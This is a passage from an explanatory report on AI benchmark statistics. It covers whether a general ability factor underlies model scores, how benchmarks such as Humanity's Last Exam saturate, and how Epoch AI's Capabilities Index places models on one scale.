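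*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, using ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a later set of the firm's results, limited to leading models.

The research group Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of the individual correlations may be very imprecise, because Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not significant at the usual 5% level.

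Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the lowest estimate of the general factor. It covers more varied tasks than the other studies, including video understanding, operating a computer and a factory-building game. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of similar models.

| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Typical correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
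| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 | 0.56 | at least 58% (component) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 0.73 | 66% (factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | not given | 75% (factor) |
| Epoch AI, rank correlations | at least 5 per pair | 17 | 0.73 | not given |
| Epoch AI, component analysis | models with 8 or more scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | not given | about 50% (component) |
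| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | not given | 90% (component) |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations | 12 | 0.79 | 79% (component) |

Most of these shares are well above the 40 to 60% usual for people, partly because AI test scores contain less measurement error. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores are very reliable. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability (the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of a test) of 0.97 for their AI tests, and suggest that 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for the parts of a Wechsler test.

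Dividing the average correlation between tests by their reliability removes the effect of measurement error. This raises the human average from about 0.48 to 0.62 and the AI average from 0.73 to 0.75, closing nearly half of the gap between them.

None of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability, and adding visual tests might weaken the general factor considerably. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, which is among the best single measures of g in people. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.68), but a general factor found in text-based benchmarks may not extend to pictures.

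### Release date, size and shared data

Newer models are better at almost everything, so a table of scores covering many years will show high correlations between tests, for much the same reason that a sample mixing six-year-olds with twelve-year-olds would.

In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This shared trend alone would make the two benchmarks correlate at √0.47 × √0.72 = 0.58, even if their scores were uncorrelated among models released on the same day.

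Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below the line. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71. The trend therefore inflates the general factor, but most of the factor remains without it.

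Size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. The gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and slower after that.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of problem from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average rank correlation between kinds of problem from 0.64 to 0.48. These averages imply that the first principal component explains about 66% of the variance before the adjustment and 51% after it.

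Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for the size of the AI models. In an ordinary factor model, this factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. When Kearns included size and allowed for an S-shaped relation between ability and scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the same model without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-shaped relation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from size.

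Shared training data are harder to control for than a date or a parameter count, and Krakauer adds that developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Near-copies of a model are an extreme case because they share nearly everything, but they do not seem to explain Ilić and Gignac's result, which was much the same in samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models.

Whether researchers should remove these influences depends on what they want to know. If a larger network is better at every skill, size is a cause of the general factor, and removing its effect removes part of what researchers are trying to measure. But knowing that newer models are usually better doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month. For that kind of choice, Zhu recommends comparing models within a single release window.

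### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI compared its components with those from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, and the second had borderline statistical significance. Models with high scores on the second component did well on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools, and badly on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

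Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks, so a developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the tasks need unrelated abilities, and models improve at all of them because developers work on each one separately.

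Benchmark scores would look similar whether the general factor reflects a single underlying ability or developers' choices to train many skills at once. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI suggests a better test: finding an unusual task that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders to do because they do not know what the training data contain.

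More training compute seems to raise a model's general ability without changing its profile. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 analysis of open models, found that the best scores on the first component rose clearly with training compute, while the best scores on the second and third hardly changed. So differences in profile must come from something else, such as the choice of training data.

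Quantitative reasoning is the skill that most often departs from the general factor. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports that ability in most academic subjects is close to general ability, while high-school and college mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly. Very hard mathematics also helps define Claudiness, and both mathematics tests that Burnell and colleagues used belong to their reasoning factor.

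### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer bases his claim that the general factor has risen and fallen on a comparison of four periods. He used four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
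| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall does not appear when Krakauer adds models one at a time and recalculates the share for all the models added so far. The share then stays above 90%, because the older models keep the range of ability wide.

The samples are too small to establish that the correlations fell. Suppose a single pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.90 among the eight models of the second period and at 0.73 among the seven of the third. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. An average of six correlations is only somewhat more precise, because all six come from the same few models.

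The evidence from the last period is weaker still because it covers only four models. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from −0.91 to 0.98. Small samples also inflate the first-component share, since four models can differ along at most three dimensions. With four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce an average first-component share of roughly 60%, close to the 64% Krakauer found. He acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor.

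Even if the correlations did fall, the cause may be range restriction. By the formula for selected groups, a correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.73 if the standard deviation of general ability shrank to 55% of its earlier value, and to 0.43 if it shrank to 29%. In both cases, general ability would influence every benchmark as strongly as before.

Krakauer gives some models' general scores but not the standard deviation for each period. The scores run from 0 for the weakest of 19 models to 100 for the strongest. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4, both from the second period, scored 0 and 58, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both from the last period, each scored 100.

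Range restriction could account for the whole fall. If the standard deviation was about 20 points in the second period, it would have to be about 6 in the last. It would be about 6 if the other two models in the last period scored 90, which is plausible because GPT-4o had already reached 86 in the period before. This check is rough because these scores come from five benchmarks and the table above uses four.

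Ceiling effects may also have contributed. On the five-benchmark set, the average score rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, which left less room for good models to differ.

After Krakauer removed the first component, MATH still clustered with GPQA Diamond (a correlation of 0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). He calls these clusters reasoning and execution. Correlations between the clusters were mostly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and he takes this as evidence that models gain one kind of skill at the expense of another.

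The negative correlations are weak evidence of such a trade-off, because the method produces them even without a trade-off. When five benchmarks have equal loadings, removing the first component leaves five remainders that add up to zero for every model. The variance of their sum is therefore zero, so if the remainders have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/4, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

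The clusters have better support. When he removed the time trend and kept the general factor, all the correlations were positive, but highest within the clusters (0.90 and 0.86) and lowest between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (0.47). The clusters may still reflect difficulty as much as kinds of skill, since GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than the other two benchmarks. The reasoning cluster was also unstable. With the general factor removed, its two benchmarks correlated at 0.92 in the second period and 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each period.

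### The strongest models

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) ran the closest AI equivalent of the split-sample studies of people. They ranked 4,576 open models by their total score on six benchmarks. Then they moved a window of 500 models up the ranking and calculated the effective number of dimensions at each step. The shares below assume that the variance outside the first component is evenly divided.

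| Position in the ranking | Effective number of dimensions | Approximate first-component share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest models | 2.65 | 59% |
| Upper middle | 1.40 | 84% |
| Strongest models | 2.52 | 60% |

Over most of the range, the general factor became stronger as ability rose, which is the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts. The weakest models may look varied partly because their scores are close to chance, so many of the differences between them come from luck. Among the strongest models, the factor became weaker. In a separate comparison using random samples from each group, the strongest models had 1.08 more dimensions than the upper-middle group (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.35). Sha and Zhao suggest that this is because the developers of the strongest models had different priorities, such as reasoning, following instructions or knowledge.

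Ranking models by total score can create negative correlations between benchmarks, as Arden and Plomin warned for tests of people. The largest dimension in a window could therefore be a trade-off between benchmarks rather than a general factor, and we cannot tell the two apart from the effective number of dimensions. The confidence interval is also too narrow if many of the models are near-copies, because the calculation treats each as independent. The leaderboard stopped accepting new models in March 2025, so these are not today's strongest models.

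The same leaderboard shows how much the choice of models matters. Scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at about 0.50 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 better-known ones. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well one score can represent two benchmarks that correlate at r. If the score gives positive weight to both, the lower of its two correlations with them can be at most

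√((1 + r) / 2)

The limit is 0.87 when the correlation is 0.50 and 0.42 when it is −0.64. A combined score would work well for comparing models across the whole leaderboard but badly for choosing among the 188.

Ceilings can also distort this kind of analysis. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the effective number of dimensions fell by 28% as AI agents improved from solving 25% of the tasks to solving 66%. The fall disappeared when Sha and Zhao looked only at 70 tasks on which the spread of results had hardly changed.

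Zhu's data are much more recent, taken from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Each of the 96 rows is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and only the first component was larger than random data would produce. This is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of the factor among leading models.

The sample still covers a wide range of ability. Release date explained about half of the variance in general-factor scores. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the variance explained by three factors together fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

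Zhu also tested how much information a single score leaves out. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as carrying out a bank's procedures. Zhu left out one of these at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11 benchmarks. The simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear with linear methods, which gave the best predictions, but with methods based on decision trees the average predicted better than the three factors. A single score therefore seems to leave out a small amount of real information.

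Zhu analysed the 96 configurations as one group, so the results do not show whether the factor is weaker among the best of them. A direct test would compare the factor's strength in the upper and lower halves of a group of models released within a few months of each other, using benchmarks hard enough to challenge the best models.

### Whether guessing is an ability

One of Zhu's 12 benchmarks, Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, tests knowledge across many fields and penalises wrong answers. A model's score therefore depends on how often it guesses instead of declining to answer, as well as on what it knows.

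The penalty can separate two models that know the same things. Suppose each knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and the test deducts a point for every wrong answer. A model that guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 50 loses 30 points and finishes with 20. A model that guesses wrongly on 10% loses 5 points and finishes with 45. Without the penalty, both would score 50.

How often a model guesses depends partly on its ability to distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't. It also depends on how confident the model has to be before it answers, which is closer to a policy that developers can change through training or instructions. The guessing rate alone does not separate the two, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero even if it could not tell which questions it could answer.

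Researchers could separate them by telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer and then raising it. If the model withheld mostly wrong answers as the penalty rose, that would show an ability to recognise its own likely errors. A model without that ability would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Differences in how readily models guess can also lower the correlation between a test that penalises wrong answers and other benchmarks, and so make the general factor look weaker. Zhu's exploratory three-factor analysis may show this effect. After adjustment for release date, AA-Omniscience had a loading of 0.69 on the factor for work-like tasks and only 0.12 on the factor for academic knowledge, where GPQA Diamond had a loading of 0.95. Perhaps the training that makes models dependable on long tasks also makes them more willing to decline questions, but the loadings are too imprecise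 to establish this. Evaluators can avoid confusing guessing policy with knowledge by reporting the share of correct answers and the guessing rate separately.

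## How AI benchmarks stop separating the strongest models

Researchers can study how the strongest models' abilities correlate only if benchmarks still show differences between those models. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer does so reliably. Usually, scores approach the maximum, the gaps between the best models become smaller than the sampling error, and eventually wrong answer keys and leaked questions account for most of the remaining differences.

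### From high scores to saturation

Sampling error arises because a benchmark's questions are only a sample of those its makers could have asked. Suppose two models score 94% and 96% on 200 questions, getting 12 and 8 wrong. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), or 1.7 percentage points for the first model and 1.4 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap therefore runs from −2.3 to 6.3 points, so the model with the lower score could well be the better one. At these scores, the benchmark would need about 910 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

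This calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. Comparing them question by question is more precise, but still not precise enough to separate these two. In the best case, the second model's 8 errors are all among the first model's 12, so the models differ on only four questions, all of which the second model got right. If the models were equally good, one of them would still get all four right one time in eight.

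Sampling error also shrinks near the maximum score, but the gaps between models shrink faster. On an item response curve with a slope of 1, scores of 94% and 96% correspond to a difference in ability of 0.43 units. On questions hard enough for both models to score around 50%, the same difference would produce scores of about 45% and 55%. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the scores would rise to 5 points, but the gap would grow to 10.6 points, which is just enough to separate the models.

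Errors in the answer key also make the strongest models harder to tell apart, because the number of these errors stays the same while the models' own errors become rarer. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong and the models never give those same wrong answers, no model can score above 95%.

| Model's error rate on correctly keyed questions | Reported score | Share of lost marks due to the key |
|---|---|---|
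| 40% | 57% | 12% |
| 10% | 86% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 51% |
| 1% | 94% | 84% |

A perfect model would score 95% on this benchmark. With 200 questions, a model that scores 96% must have matched at least two of the ten wrong answers in the key. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions, or it may have seen the key during training, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can raise a model's score above that of a model that knows the right answers.

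*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues. It cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Scores also increasingly depended on how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training.

Readers of published comparisons often can't tell whether a gap between models is real. In a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

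### Sensitivity curves

A benchmark measures ability well only within a limited range. Its sensitivity curve shows how uncertain an estimate of a model's ability would be at each ability level. To draw the sensitivity curve, an analyst fits an S-shaped curve relating ability to score, measures how far actual scores typically fall from that curve, and divides this distance by the curve's slope to convert it from percentage points into units of ability.

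Suppose the slope parameter is 1 and scores typically differ from the curve by 2 percentage points. The uncertainty in a model's ability is then 0.08 units if it scores 50%, 0.42 units at 95% and 2 units at 99%. Scores of 5% and 1% give the same uncertainties as 95% and 99%, respectively.

These figures assume that the scatter is the same everywhere, which probably overstates the uncertainty at the ends of the curve. If the scatter came only from which questions happened to be asked, it would shrink near the maximum score, and the uncertainty at 95% would be 2.3 times that at 50% instead of 5.3 times. The sensitivity curve would then be the standard error that psychologists calculate from test information.

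Benchmark designers have to choose between measuring one ability level precisely and covering a wide range of levels. The table compares two 1,000-question benchmarks in which every question has a slope of 1. All the questions in the first have a difficulty of 0, while those in the second are spread evenly in difficulty from −4 to 4.

| Model's ability | Standard error, all questions at difficulty 0 | Standard error, difficulties from −4 to 4 |
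|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The benchmark with the wider range is less precise for average models but lasts longer as models improve.

Like an item response curve, a sensitivity curve assumes that a single ability determines the score. A programming benchmark may measure models' programming ability precisely but their general ability much less precisely, no matter how many questions it has.

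### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because a benchmark can still separate models that have all passed the human level.

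They measure saturation with an index from 0 to 1:

1. Take the scores of the top five models.
2. Calculate the standard errors of the first and fifth scores, using the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself.
3. Divide the gap between the two scores by the standard error of their difference. Call the result R.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

If the best model scores 96% and the fifth scores 94% on 200 questions, the formula uses 14 questions instead of 200. The 2-point gap then has a standard error of 8.2 points, so R, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.24 and the index is 0.94. The researchers call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

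They applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them well known. The index was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high.

These counts depend heavily on the second step. The researchers used the square root to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full 200 questions, the index in the example would be 0.43, which counts as moderate. When they recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks with the full number of questions, the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category (out of five). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

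The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it measures only how close the top scores are. If the top five models scored between 28% and 30% on the same 200 questions, the index would be 0.99.

The researchers then checked which properties of a benchmark went with a high index.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Up to 24 months, over 60 months | 43% of the newer and 55% of the older ones were saturated |
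| Number of questions | All 60 | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
| Authorship | Expert-curated, crowdsourced | Expert-curated ones were less saturated at similar ages |
| Access to questions | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No clear difference |
| Use of templates | 14 with, 46 without | No clear difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only ones were more saturated, but also older |
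| Citations | All 60 | No clear link after adjusting for age |

Age and number of questions had the most consistent effects when the researchers analysed the properties together, although the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index. If the 94% and 96% scores came from 20,000 questions instead of 200, the index would fall from 0.94 to 0.55.

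The result for private benchmarks is weak because there were only four. If two were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of saturated private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%. Keeping questions private still makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, but it can't prevent saturation from real improvement. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such saturation is sometimes good news. If the questions are sound and cover the skill well, a saturated benchmark may mean that models have mastered the skill.

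### The life of Humanity's Last Exam

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to replace saturated benchmarks. Leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The two organisations offered $500,000 in prizes for hard questions with short, checkable answers, and nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed.

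Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* includes only questions that several leading models could not answer or, if multiple-choice, answered no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then narrowed these to 2,700 public questions and a private set for checking whether models had been trained too closely on the public ones.

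This filter guaranteed low initial scores for at least the models used in it. When the benchmark came out in early 2025, every model its makers tested scored below 10%, according to Scale Labs.

The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. If 2% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answer keys and the models matched none of them, all 1,400 would pass and make up 11% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. Careful human review is therefore more important when questions are chosen because models fail them.

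The makers paid people to report errors until March 2025 and removed the questions in which they confirmed one. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They then added some replacements, for a final set of 2,500 questions.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 55.5% in tests by Artificial Analysis, which used only the 2,158 questions without images. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The rise is too large for changes in test conditions alone to explain, but these results are not directly comparable. Tools can help with calculations, and web search, if it was available, might find information that the search models of 2025 missed, or even the published answers.

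The benchmark could still separate some, but not all, of the leading models while scores were well below the maximum. On Scale Labs' own leaderboard, the best model was clearly ahead at 54.8%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The next five scored between 44.3% and 46.5% and shared second place, because the leaderboard ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than a direct test of the difference. With margins of about 2 points each, it requires a gap of about 4 points, while the direct test requires about 2.8.

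By September 2026, HLE's makers were preparing for what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling", the point at which faults in the questions limit the scores. The Center for AI Safety released an updated version, HLE-Rolling, which includes corrections from outside experts and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

The makers also released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, after cleaning up the original questions with help from researchers in the relevant fields. Half the set tests reasoning and the other half tests knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with HLE-Diamond in October.

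The refinement improved the questions but reduced statistical precision. At a score of 68%, the margin of error is 2.9 points with 1,000 questions, compared with 1.8 with 2,500. A larger set reduces only sampling error, not the error from wrong answers in the answer key, which matters more as models improve.

The division into two halves also makes the scores easier to interpret:

| Model | Overall | Reasoning | Knowledge |
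|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

The overall gap of 4 points has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 8 points, so it is just short of statistical significance. The knowledge gap of 8 points is clearer, with an interval from 2 to 14. The two models reason equally well on these questions, but one has more of the knowledge they require, which a single score doesn't show.

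HLE-Diamond also gives more weight to vision, with images in 27% of its questions compared with 14% in the original. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't process images only the text of these questions and still scores them on all 1,000. Such a model can score no more than about 73% unless it can answer some of the image questions from the text alone. Differences between its score and those of models that can process images therefore partly reflect that ability.

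HLE-Diamond's scores are more trustworthy than the original HLE's, but the best model scored 68% soon after the test's release, so there is not much room to improve. The original HLE was a leading test for less than two years. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists it under "Legacy", along with MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

### Full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad

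New questions keep models from seeing a test in advance, but strong models can still reach the maximum score. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets six new problems each year. In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100%, AFP reported. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

The contest's difficulty suited the students, since 99% of them scored below the maximum, but it was too easy to show which of the two AI systems was better or how far beyond the contest either could go. Six problems are also too few to show that a system is reliable. If the problems were equally hard, a system with only a 61% chance of solving each one would solve all six 5% of the time.

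### The limits of harder questions

Removing easy questions from a benchmark does little by itself to separate the strongest models. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. The gap in percentage points is almost twice as large on the shorter version, but it represents the same four or five problems. Dropping solved problems saves money and makes a leaderboard easier to read, but only new, harder problems can provide more information about the best models.

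Someone has to know the answers to those new problems. Humanity's Last Exam goes beyond what any one person knows because each expert wrote questions about a narrow field. A model that does well on it has wider expertise than any contributor, but this method can't produce a question that no contributor can answer.

Using ever more specialised questions can also change what a benchmark measures, as Hernández-Orallo warned about tests for people. The two leading models score much lower on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond than on the other half, which suggests that obscure facts now account for much of its difficulty. Such questions can keep scores low without testing harder reasoning. Scale Labs notes that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

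Grading also becomes less certain. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis has another AI model compare each answer with the key, so an error in the key can make the grade wrong. When a strong model's answer differs from the key, evaluators need an expert to determine which is right, and for the hardest questions only a few people in the world may be able to do so.

Evaluators can use models to find questions that may have a wrong answer key, for example by rechecking the key wherever several models agree on a different answer. But this finds only the errors that lower scores. If the models make the same mistake as the question's author, their answers are marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck the question. To avoid this bias, evaluators would also need to check a random sample of the questions where models' answers were marked correct.

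Stricter scoring can restore some differences between models without harder questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts in groups of four related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across a whole group to get credit, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

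The gap between the best and worst of the five grew about sixfold, but the sampling error also grew about fourfold because there are only 136 groups. The benchmark therefore separates models better than before, but by much less than the new scores suggest. Stricter scoring also changes what the benchmark measures. It shows how consistently a model handles easy tasks, which matters to anyone who relies on the model, but not how hard a problem the model can solve.

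## Putting many benchmarks on one ability scale

Each benchmark distinguishes between AI models over only part of the range of ability, so tracking progress over several years requires combining benchmarks of different difficulty. The best-known attempt is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places both models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, which restores the precision lost at high levels of ability. But because the ECI assumes that each model has a single general ability, it can't represent separate abilities that are no longer closely correlated.

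### How the index works

The index uses the item response curve, but treats a whole benchmark as one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI knows only the scores, and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit those scores as closely as possible.

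Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

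ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply than WeirdML does, but it stops being useful at a lower ability level. For models at 169 and 174, the formula predicts scores of 87% and 91% on WeirdML, and 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI.

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study that introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that have taken several benchmarks link the others. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and three models have these scores:

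| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Late | not tested | 50% |

The middle model scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts its ability 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 27% on the new benchmark, which puts its ability 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The new benchmark is therefore 30 points harder than the old one. The early model scores 50% on the old benchmark and the late model scores 50% on the new one, so each model's ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. The late model is therefore also 30 points ahead of the early one, although they have never taken the same test.

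The link is only as accurate as the middle model's scores. If that model had scored 99.5% on the old benchmark, it would be 53 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and at 99.9% it would be 69 points above. A change of 0.4 percentage points would therefore move both the new benchmark and the late model by 16 points. New benchmarks have the opposite problem, because few models do well on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are.

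Benchmark scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fits the model on a raw scale and then stretches and shifts it so that two well-known models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5, get 130 and 150. If their raw values were 1.8 and 2.6, for example, a model with a raw value of 3.0 would get

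130 + 20 × (3.0 − 1.8) / (2.6 − 1.8) = 160

These two anchor models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin applies to its position relative to them. The scale has no true zero, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

### The Bayesian fit and the four-score rule

Epoch AI used to look for the single best set of values. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which finds many sets of values that could plausibly have produced the scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models.

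The method starts with wide, flat prior distributions for capability and difficulty, and does not use a model's release date, developer or computing power. It then draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that better fit the scores appear more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

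The chance that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it ranks higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this chance at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. The switch itself moved scores by only about one point on average among models stronger than GPT-4.

Real scores don't fall exactly on the curve, so the method also allows for scatter. Each benchmark has its own amount of scatter, which shrinks towards the ends of the curve. If scores on a benchmark typically miss by 10 percentage points where the curve predicts 50%, they should miss by 6 where it predicts 90% and by 2 where it predicts 99%.

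A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores outside that range are little help in estimating how far a model's ability is above or below a benchmark's difficulty. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including zeros and full marks. The rule would exclude a very strong model that scored above 0.9 on all but three of its benchmarks, so Epoch AI has to keep adding hard ones.

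Perfect scores cause another difficulty, because the distribution Epoch AI uses for the scatter can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI changes such scores to 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the choice of these values affects the results. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a typical scatter of 10 percentage points in the middle of the score range, a perfect score entered as 0.999 fits best, on its own, with a capability about 44 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The best fit would be 36 points above if the score were entered as 0.99, and 49 if it were entered as 0.9999. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the strongest models have the most scores of 100%.

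### Current scores and how laboratories use them

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 later that month.

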